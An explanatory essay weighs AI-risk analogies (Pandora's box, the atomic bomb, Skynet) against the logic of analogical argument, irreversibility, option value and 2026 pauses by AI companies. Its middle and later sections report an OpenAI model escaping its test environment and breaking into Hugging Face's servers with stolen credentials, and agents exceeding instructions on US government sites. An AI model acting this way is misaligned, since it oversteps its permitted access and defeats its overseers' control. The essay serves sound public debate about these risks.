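# Comparing advanced AI to Pandora's box, nuclear weapons and rogue machines

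## What the comparisons are and how an argument from analogy works

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could do permanent harm often explain the danger by comparing AI with something better known. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 comparisons for AI, both hopeful and fearful. Many of the fearful ones come from myth, the history of the atomic bomb, or films.

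Frampton's newspaper column *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all* (2026) retells the Greek myth of Pandora. Zeus gave Pandora a box and told her never to open it. She opened it, and hardship, pain and sorrow spread through a world that never fully recovered. Frampton finds the story "surprisingly like" current work on AI and wants people to heed the warnings of AI's own makers while there is time. The comparison implies that once a dangerous AI system is out, nobody will be able to undo the damage without unacceptable losses.

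The most common comparison is with the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that it has "won out" over the others. In 2024 the commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In 2026 the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, in *Professor med KI-advarsel*, ran a headline likening AI to nuclear weapons. The article below it reported a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, that AI companies themselves think development is going too fast. Both uses of the comparison rest on the claim that AI, like the bomb, puts survival at stake, but they point to opposite policies, since the commission called for a race and Bengio was warning about the pace.

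The film machine in the news in 2026 was Skynet, the military computer network in *The Terminator* that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, report that "Skynet Day" became shorthand for 22 July 2026. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment where it was being tested, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Kellman and Bahr also mention HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that reads the astronauts' lips and decides to kill them. The claim in these comparisons is that a machine may turn against the people it was built to serve, although Kellman and Bahr add that Skynet itself "is not at hand".

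Three terms recur in these warnings. A superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, describes it as the point at which AI trains each successive model of AI. Misalignment means that an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend. The worry, as Philbrick (2026) explains in a newsletter for the magazine *Slate*, is that a system able to improve itself might also outwit human efforts to control it, and that if its aims were wrong by then, people might have no way to correct them.

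### Metaphor, analogy, precedent and fiction

A metaphor, such as "AI is escaping from its box", describes one thing as if it were another and leaves the listener to find the point. An analogy is an argument that because two things are alike in known respects, they are probably alike in a further one. The familiar thing is the source case (the bomb, say) and the thing under discussion is the target case (advanced AI). The Institute for Law & AI review makes much the same distinction but then uses the two words more or less interchangeably, on the grounds that people seem to process metaphors and analogies in similar ways. That is sensible for a study of persuasion but less helpful for weighing evidence, because a bare metaphor has no conclusion to check.

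Many metaphors contain an analogy. In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) takes an example from the poet A. E. Housman, who said he could no more define poetry than a terrier can define a rat. Gentner explains that the likeness is between two relations, the terrier's to the rat and the poet's to poetry, not between poetry and a rat. "She's a giraffe", by contrast, conveys only that someone is tall.

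A historical precedent is an event that really happened. It is naturally used as part of a reference class, the set of past cases from which one estimates the probability of a new case. For example, to estimate whether states can control a new dangerous technology, one would count how many of the dangerous technologies they have tried to control stayed under control. The count has to include both failures and successes, so one memorable case is not enough. A fictional scenario is a sequence of events that somebody made up. However detailed it is, it adds no observation to a reference class, because a writer chose the ending.

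One phrase can mix several of these. The break-in at Hugging Face is a precedent, and investigators can examine what the model did and why. Calling it "Skynet" uses fiction as a metaphor. We could learn the same things about AI from the break-in if *The Terminator* had never been made. Someone who expects AI to start a nuclear war because of the name is arguing from analogy, and needs to explain which similarity between OpenAI's model and the network in the film supports that expectation.

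### How a likeness supports a conclusion

Arguments from analogy share a simple form. The source and target have certain known features in common, and the source has a further feature, so the target probably has that feature too, or a similar one. The philosopher Paul Bartha points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), that bad arguments fit this form as well as good ones do, and that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling them apart.

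An argument from analogy is not strong just because the things compared have many likenesses. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so, however many formal parallels one adds to the list.

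In a 1966 book, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave a clearer picture of what is missing. She set out an analogy as a table with one column for each case. The table below shows Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets.

| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| Known likeness | has a moon | has moons |
| Known likeness | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
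| Predicted likeness | supports life | may support life |

Each row shows a similarity between the two cases, and each column shows how the features of one case relate to each other, for instance whether having a moon has anything to do with supporting life. Hesse gave the columns as much weight as the rows, though people who argue by analogy tend to focus on the rows. She required that the source's features be causally connected to the feature the argument transfers, that nobody has shown the target to lack the essential parts of that connection, and that the two cases have some observable similarity.

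These conditions are roughly right but a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them colour, crooked path, swift motion and the power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracts the fluid, so Franklin predicted that it would attract lightning too. His argument was a good one even though he knew only of a strong correlation between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal, not of a cause linking them.

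Gentner, a psychologist, asked which parts of the source people carry over in an analogy. Gentner distinguishes attributes, which belong to one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). People who learn that an atom is like the solar system keep the relations and drop the attributes, so they don't infer that the nucleus is yellow.

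They do not keep every relation, either. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, yet only "more massive" passes over to the nucleus and the electron. The reason lies in how the relations hang together. Sun and planet pull on each other with equal force, and force equals mass times acceleration, so

mass of planet × acceleration of planet = mass of sun × acceleration of sun.

The lighter body therefore accelerates more and does most of the moving. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution form one system in which a change to any part affects the others, and the same system holds in the simple model of the atom that the analogy describes. Temperature plays no part in this system. People are more likely to carry over a relation that belongs to a connected system than one that stands alone, a preference Gentner calls the systematicity principle.

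This account has held up well as a description of how people think, but it fails as a test of whether an analogy is sound in cases like one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the planetary scientist Christopher McKay. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. This extra similarity makes the analogy more systematic, but it also makes the conclusion less likely, because cold makes it harder for life to survive.

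The analogies that come to mind are also not always sound. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment by Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino in which people had to write a persuasive analogy for a new situation. Each situation had the same underlying structure as the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of participants used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not. A computer that breaks out of its confinement looks much like the computers in films, so Skynet would occur to people on 22 July whether or not the two cases had the same underlying structure.

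### Bartha's test, with one good analogy and one bad one

Bartha's own proposal, from 2010, starts with the columns and sets two conditions. First, the source must have a clear connection between the known likenesses and the predicted one. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which means that there is no critical disanalogy. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion, and it is critical if it removes something the connection depends on.

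Galileo's 1610 argument that the moon has mountains is a strong argument from analogy. He saw points of light through his telescope on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The same thing happens on Earth at dawn, when the sun lights the peaks before the valleys because light travels in straight lines and reaches high ground first. There was no reason to think that light or shadow behaved differently on the moon. The reasoning was precise enough that Galileo could also make a reasonable estimate of the mountains' height.

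Reid's argument fails at the first condition. Earth orbits the sun, has a moon and turns on its axis, but Reid could not show that these features produce life or reliably accompany it. Jupiter has all of them too. Sunlight may have something to do with life, but Reid's list of similarities doesn't show what else life needs or whether Mars has it. John Stuart Mill dismissed the argument because people knew so little about the planets, while Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because Reid concluded only that life there was "not unreasonable" to suppose. A weak conclusion needs less support, so a warning about AI that moves from "could" to "will" needs a stronger argument for the second claim.

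The test also shows that a comparison can be sound for one conclusion and unsound for another. Gibbons compares the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of leading AI companies, who make consequential decisions about releasing AI models. In the nuclear case, relying on a single decision-maker creates the danger that one person's error could kill millions. Something similar could hold for AI, so the comparison supports the view that one person should not decide alone. But a launch order kills directly, whereas the harm from a released model, as Gibbons notes, comes later, when other people use it maliciously. Because of this critical disanalogy, the comparison does not support the conclusion that supervising the person at the top would contain the danger from AI, as it might with missiles.

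### What a comparison can be used for

The modest use of a comparison is to illustrate a point. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, opens *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence". The scene makes Amodei's question vivid but isn't evidence for any answer. Amodei also complains in the essay about warnings in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", which is consistent with opening on a film scene as long as the scene only illustrates.

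A comparison can also suggest a hypothesis. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against muscle spasm when one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Until then only morphine had done that. Schaumann guessed that the new drug might also relieve pain. That guess justified trials on animals and then on people, which proved him right. Franklin likewise treated the lightning argument as a reason to run a test rather than as proof, and ended it with the words "Let the experiment be made."

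Even when an analogy only supplies vocabulary, that vocabulary can direct research or policy for years. Nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms were something like tuning forks, so they searched the light that atoms give off for the frequency patterns of a vibrating instrument. Quantum theory later explained those spectra in an entirely different way. Speaking about AI weapons in 2016, the US general Paul Selva used the phrase "Terminator conundrum", which Kellman and Bahr explain as the problem of machines that can make life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. The phrase is handy, but it makes listeners picture a humanoid killer when the machine might be a program that ranks targets. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, separates conceptual analogies from predictive ones, and a comparison can give people good words for a subject without predicting anything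 about it.

One real case is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. Nuclear missiles refute the claim that no invention could ever threaten millions of people within an hour, but they do not show whether AI is such an invention. The break-in at Hugging Face likewise refutes the claim that an AI model could never get out of its test environment, which a fictional example such as Skynet could not do.

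The most demanding use of an analogy is to support a probability. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. Comparisons for AI have no such shared equations. Counting shared properties doesn't give a reliable probability either, because there is no correct way to count them ("dangerous" could be one property or five) and nobody draws them at random. Mill had hoped this would work, so that two things that agree in nine out of ten known properties would have a 90% chance of agreeing in the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the presentation of an analogy "always partisan", since an advocate picks out likenesses and a critic picks out differences. A usable probability needs either a well-understood connection or a reference class assembled without regard to how the cases turned out.

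### Counting one likeness three times

Textbooks commonly say that several analogies for the same conclusion are stronger than one, which is true only if the analogies are independent.

Suppose someone gives a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that people will permanently lose control of some AI system. They then hear an analogy and judge that they would be twice as likely to find such a likeness if the claim were true as if it were false, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. Under Bayes' rule, they multiply the odds by this ratio to get 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

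Suppose a speaker offers three analogies, Pandora's box, the atomic bomb and Skynet, each with a ratio of 2. If the listener treats them as independent, the odds double three times, from 1:9 to 8:9. The probability of the claim rises from 10% to about 47%.

The error is in the second and third multiplications. Each ratio should measure what an analogy adds once the listener has taken the earlier ones into account. If the speaker chose all three because each involves something dangerous getting out of human control, they rest on the same likeness, and the later ratios should be close to 1. If the later two are each 1.1, the odds come to 2.42 to 9, a probability of about 21%. If they are exactly 1, the probability stays at 18%. If the speaker would have found three alarming comparisons whether or not the claim was true, the comparisons are not evidence for it, and the listener should stay at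 10%.

The same mistake can also make the estimate too low. A sceptic with three comforting comparisons, each with a ratio of one half, could reduce the 10% to about 1.4%.

The figure of 2 is invented for the example, and any such figure is hard to justify. Evidence raises a probability only if it is new, and most people who hear the bomb comparison already know about the bomb. For this reason some philosophers, including Wesley Salmon, use analogy at an earlier stage, to help decide whether a hypothesis deserves a serious starting probability at all. Observation then raises or lowers that probability. On this view, even the first step from 10% to 18% is doubtful for a listener who had thought about the bomb before settling on 10%.

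### Barak's objection

Some critics would rather avoid most of these comparisons. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) that present-day AI is "fundamentally new" and that people do not understand it well enough to predict much from its resemblance to anything else. He distrusts both reassuring articles that say AI is nothing new because it is just like some familiar thing and alarming ones that say it will certainly cause some outcome because it is just like another.

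The strongest support for this comes from critics' description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which is true in the sense that developers train the models to reproduce the statistics of human text. Barak compares two sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The larger version was slightly better at predicting text, giving the correct next piece a probability of roughly 17.7%, against 14% for the smaller one. But accuracy on three-digit subtraction rose from 9.2% to 94.2%. Someone reasoning from the parrot metaphor would have expected only a small improvement in subtraction.

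Barak grants that metaphors can be excellent aids to intuition. Alan Turing, for example, arrived at the theoretical model of the computer by thinking about a human clerk who calculates on squared paper. But Barak recommends the narrower claim "This aspect of AI is like X" over "AI is like X".

The obvious reply is that people can only think about something unprecedented by starting from what they know. Kluth (2026) takes this view in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* and draws on Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons to understand the threat from AI. Even judging AI to be fundamentally new requires comparing it with older technologies. In some fields, analogy may be the only guide. Archaeologists inferred the probable meaning of odd marks on ancient Moche pots in Peru from the practice of living Peruvian potters, who mark their pots to tell them apart in a shared kiln.

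The reply is right about where thinking starts, but it supports the conclusions less well. Nobody can watch a Moche potter at work, but researchers can test existing AI systems, and each result reduces the need for comparisons. Superintelligence is a harder case because there is none to test, so the comparisons will probably keep more influence than their quality deserves. Barak's narrower sentence can still be used there. Saying that "a few people could decide to release a superintelligence, as one person can decide to launch a missile" states the likeness, so a critic can find out who would have to agree, while "AI is like the bomb" offers nothing definite to examine.

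## Pandora's box and the claim that release cannot be undone

People who compare AI with Pandora's box usually mean only that once somebody lets a dangerous system out, nobody can put it back. The comparison is therefore already limited to one aspect, as Barak recommends.

The oldest surviving account of Pandora's box is in *Works and Days*, which the Greek poet Hesiod composed around 700 BC. After Prometheus steals fire from heaven, Zeus takes revenge by having the craftsman god Hephaestus make the first woman, Pandora, and sending her to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus. Epimetheus takes her in, although Prometheus had warned him never to accept a present from Zeus. Pandora lifts the lid off the box, which in the poem is a large storage jar, and toil, sickness and countless other evils escape among humans. She puts the lid back, as Zeus intends, when only hope is left inside.

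The jar became a box through a mistranslation. Scholars usually trace it to the Dutch humanist Erasmus, who in the early sixteenth century used a Latin word for a small box where Hesiod has *pithos*, a storage jar. Later storytellers also changed the plot. In Frampton's version Zeus tells Pandora never to open the box, but Hesiod mentions no such order. The modern story is therefore about someone who ignores a warning, while in Hesiod's poem a god plans the disaster as a punishment, and it is hard to see what Pandora could have done about it. Readers disagree about whether the jar keeps hope safe for people or keeps it from them.

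People also say "the genie is out of the bottle" to mean that a release cannot be undone, although in the original story the genie goes back in. In the *One Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed vessel, and an enormous spirit comes out and threatens to kill him. The fisherman says he cannot believe that anything so large fitted inside. The spirit climbs back in to prove it, and the fisherman seals the vessel again. Both this story and Pandora's are fiction, so neither ending is evidence about AI, but people who use either phrase about AI are making a testable claim that there is a single act of release and that it cannot be reversed.

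### Knowledge that people cannot unlearn

In arguments about AI, "irreversible" means that something cannot be undone without unacceptable sacrifice. The word is of little use until someone says what cannot be undone. It can refer to knowledge that people cannot unlearn, copies that nobody can recall, dependence on AI that a society cannot end, or an outcome, such as extinction, that nobody can repair. Any one of these claims can be true without the others.

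Two sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, disputed even the claim that the world cannot forget a published method. For their 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. They found that the work depended heavily on judgement that documents only partly conveyed. Newcomers picked it up by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing how their designs performed in tests. Later bomb programmes fit this finding. Britain, for example, took from January 1947 to October 1952 to build and test its own bomb, longer than the Manhattan Project had needed, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the first bombs were designed. Shortages of material and money explain some of that time, but probably not all of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers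 stopped work for long enough, their skill would be lost when they died, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb rather than copy it.

Knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons has been lost before, on a small scale. In the 2000s the US nuclear weapons agency needed more of a warhead material code-named Fogbank, but it had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had known how to make it had left. The agency recovered the knowledge and made the material again, after years of delay and at considerable expense.

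Part of this argument carries over to AI, because training a leading model also takes practical skill that published papers leave out, and a long halt could erode that skill. But unlike a bomb design, a finished model already contains the results of its designers' skill, stored in a file of weights (the numbers set by training). Someone who copies the file can run the model without knowing how to train one, and the model can then help them write code and learn training methods. Uninvention is therefore conceivable for AI systems that nobody has built yet, but losing the designers' skill would change very little for a model whose weights are already public.

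### Copies that nobody can recall

Whether anyone can recall a model depends on how its developer distributes it. A developer that hosts a model keeps the weights (the model's trained parameters) on its own servers and sends users only the answers, so it can withdraw the model by switching it off. If the developer releases the weights openly, anyone can download, copy and run the model, and the developer has no way to withdraw those copies.

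The Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot could have withdrawn the model until it published the weights on 4 November, but not afterwards, although the model's abilities were the same. Kimi was also close to the front of the field. It scored 55 on the index Willison cites from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

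The contrast between hosted and open-weight models is a little less sharp than it looks. Switching off a hosted model does not undo what people have already done with it, and if someone steals the weights, nobody can recall the model. A large open-weight model, meanwhile, is hard to run. Amazon's Ergo, for instance, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter its weights take up about 1.1 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Governments could make it difficult to run such a model at scale even though they could never collect every copy.

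If a company finds that its hosted model has a dangerous ability, it can withdraw the model, but this helps only until someone publishes the weights of an equally able one. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long that takes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published its weights in November. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score of 337 about three months earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

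Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, using its own index and data through May. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident. The measures also disagree on the trend. The 17-benchmark analysis found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but by Raschka's count R1 was 130 days behind, further than Llama 3.1 405B had been the year before.

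The window for withdrawing a dangerous ability therefore seems to be between two and ten months. This estimate is rough because a model could match the leaders on average but be well behind them at, say, designing pathogens. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give them more warning than the public dates suggest. The lag also depends on developers' choices, since it ends when one of them decides to publish, and a developer could decide not to.

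### Dependence and outcomes

Once people depend on a technology, the obstacle to giving it up is usually expense. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change course while a technology is new, but do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes how this could happen with AI, as tasks move from people to machines and jobs reorganise around the tasks that remain.

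Societies have given up things they depended on, though. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and for decades most of the world's cars ran on leaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Countries could phase it out because refiners had other additives and carmakers could change their engines. For much of what AI does, the substitute is a person with the right skill, and skills fade when people do not practise them. A hospital could go back to its radiologists after using AI to read scans for two years, but after thirty years it might have no radiologists left.

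People ended their dependence on leaded petrol, but they could not undo the harm to children who had grown up breathing the fumes. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to repair anything. A "permanent loss of control" is irreversible by definition, so evidence is needed on whether a loss of control over an AI system would be permanent. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 was out of its developer's control for a time, and the episode ended. If a far more capable system spread copies of itself and resisted shutdown, the loss of control might be permanent. The case for that fear has to rest on what such systems could do and what they would aim at.

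People who use the image of the box often move, without noticing, from the claim that copies cannot be recalled to the claim that outcomes cannot be undone. Moonshot cannot take back Kimi's weights, but any harm the model does may still be repairable. Irreparable harm also would not require a release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes the model that escaped in July as unreleased. Developers train a model, use it internally, offer it to customers and sometimes publish the weights. They can stop between any two of these steps, and something can go wrong at each of them. A jar with one lid represents this process poorly. Makrehchi's "one-way doors", in the plural, are a closer match, and his examples are runaway automation and the use of AI to make weapons. Someone still has to show that each door is one-way.

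### What it is worth to wait

People have a reason to wait when they cannot undo a mistake, and economists have worked out how strong that reason is. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Anyone who builds now and later learns that the area was worth more untouched cannot get it back, but anyone who waits can still build. Waiting therefore has an extra value, called option value, because it keeps a choice open until more is known. In the same year, the economist Claude Henry proved a related result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, that people who plan as if the average forecast were certain to come true will choose the irreversible action too often.

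A small example shows how this works for an AI system. Suppose there are two periods, and a safe system earns 10 in each period after its release. There is a 10% chance that the system is harmful. In that case it earns nothing, and releasing it at any time causes a permanent loss of 100. Releasing it now is worth, on average,

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

Now suppose the developer can wait for one period and will learn for certain whether the system is safe. If it is, the developer releases it and earns 10 in the remaining period. If it is not, the developer keeps it back and loses nothing. Waiting is worth

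0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Waiting is better, even though releasing now has a positive expected value and the system is probably safe. This result depends on the assumptions about both harm and learning. If someone could repair the harm for 20, releasing now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16. If waiting taught the developer nothing, releasing in the second period would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. A developer who had waited would then do better never to release the system, so waiting would be worth 0, which is less than the value of releasing now.

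| | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent and waiting reveals the truth | 8 | 9 |
| The harm costs 20 to repair and waiting reveals the truth | 16 | 9 |
| The harm is permanent and waiting teaches nothing | 8 | 0 |

In the top row, the case for waiting disappears if the chance of harm is below 1 in 11, or about 9%, or if the tests are not very good. If tests during the wait never raised a false alarm but missed some harmful systems, they would have to catch more than 90% of harmful systems for waiting to be worth more than 8.

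A larger loss makes the case for waiting much stronger. If the loss were 1,000, releasing now would be worth 18 − 100 = −82, and nobody should do it. People don't agree on a figure for extinction. If the figure is large enough, even a tiny chance that the tests have missed something is a reason never to release. Some people accept that conclusion, while others take it as a sign that averages are a poor guide when a possible loss has no limit.

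The example also leaves out two things that matter for AI. First, waiting can cause irreversible harm too, because patients may die before AI helps to find a cure. Second, the example has only one decision-maker, whereas several companies and governments are developing AI. If one of them waits, another may release a system anyway. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this problem. Suppose ten laboratories can each release a harmful system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

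Hesiod does not say how likely the jar was to be harmless or how valuable anything good inside might have been, and he gives Pandora no way to learn more by leaving it shut. Without such information, knowing that an act is irreversible is not enough to decide whether to do it now, later or never.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more exact version of the image in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines an urn full of balls, each of which is a possible idea, discovery or invention. People have drawn a great many so far, mostly white ones (beneficial) and some grey ones (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck, and that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

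As an example, he asks what would have happened if nuclear explosions had turned out to be easy to cause. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take a large industrial effort to make. If anyone could have set one off at home with ordinary materials, a few people would have done it even if nearly everybody had refrained, and cities might not have survived.

Bostrom hypothesises that technological progress will at some point make civilisation extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things in secret, states cannot reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some want mass destruction. Unlike Hesiod's jar, which does its harm no matter who is around it, a black ball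 destroys a civilisation only if nobody can stop those who would use it.

Bostrom also distinguishes between ways a technology could be ruinous, and these call for different remedies. An open-weight model that could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus would be like the easy bomb, and the remedy would be to restrict access. If a few states each felt compelled to give AI control of their weapons before a rival did, they would need an agreement, and keeping weights secret would not help. Calling AI a Pandora's box does not by itself give a reason to prefer either remedy.

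One objection is that the colour of a ball seems to be settled before anyone draws it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a similar picture, in which building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. Bostrom can reply that "by default" already allows for this, since a ball that would be black in one world might be grey in a better-governed one. The reply is fair, but it somewhat weakens the image, because people who picture an urn will think about how many balls to draw and not about how to build AI, which is what Amodei wants them to consider.

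A second difficulty is that nobody knows how many black balls there are. If people had made 1,000 harmless draws from an urn with a fixed mix, a standard rule that goes back to Laplace would put the chance of a black ball next time at 1 in 1,002. But inventions are not random draws from a fixed mix, and a long run of ploughs, clocks and vaccines may be poor evidence about superintelligence. The good record may also be biased, because an extinct civilisation could not keep one. This bias is smaller than it first seems, since Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, and most people would survive that to record it.

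Critics also worry about the proposed safeguards. Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone as a protection against technologies that any individual could use to kill millions. He acknowledges that a government with such powers could become a permanent tyranny, another irreversible harm.

### Technologies that people held back

Bostrom's claim that balls never go back into the urn is partly a claim about history, and there are cases against it. South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. The government dismantled the bombs, had most of the technical documents destroyed, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk told the public about the programme in 1993. South Africa gave up its bombs but kept the enriched uranium, and its engineers still remembered their work. Circumstances also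 made disarmament easier, since the Cold War was ending, the Cuban troops that South Africa had fought in Angola were leaving under a 1988 settlement, and the white government knew it would soon lose power.

Biologists held back a technology before they had fully developed it. In July 1974 Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience gave less reason for concern. The biologists had in effect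 acted on option value by waiting while they could still learn from the delay and then going ahead.

Matthijs Maas, who compiled the list of 55 comparisons for AI, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint of this kind is more common than people think. Abandoned technologies leave few traces, while the ones that spread are everywhere, so people who conclude that nobody ever stops a technology are counting only the ones that nobody stopped. It would also be a mistake to count every abandoned technology as a case of restraint, because some were not much use. The United States spent years trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber and gave up in 1961, when long-range missiles and ordinary bombers could already do the job. Counting that as restraint would make restraint look easier than it is.

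The usual reply is that the incentives behind AI are much stronger than in any of these cases. The scientists at Asilomar were mostly academics who depended on public grants, and hardly anyone was making money from recombinant DNA. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and Anthropic made its stock market debut in November 2026. Governments also see military advantages. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that when OpenAI paused training in September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead. AI is also harder to contain than the bomb. Makrehchi observes that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights are public.

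This reply works against anyone who expects another Asilomar, but it does not show that restraint is impossible where military incentives are strong. Biological weapons are a better test. The United States renounced them in 1969 and did give them up, and in 1972 states agreed on a convention that banned them but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Restraint on AI would therefore probably need some way for rivals to check on one another.

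### The pauses of 2026

There is now direct evidence about whether AI companies will hold back, from the companies with the most to lose commercially. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a slowdown and, according to Heath, paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as reasons the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

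Condon reports that OpenAI paused again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. By late October it had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access for frontier models in training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

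OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

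Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic also paused model launches and said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Protecting the weights matters to the claim about copies because a company can recall a hosted model only if nobody has stolen its weights.

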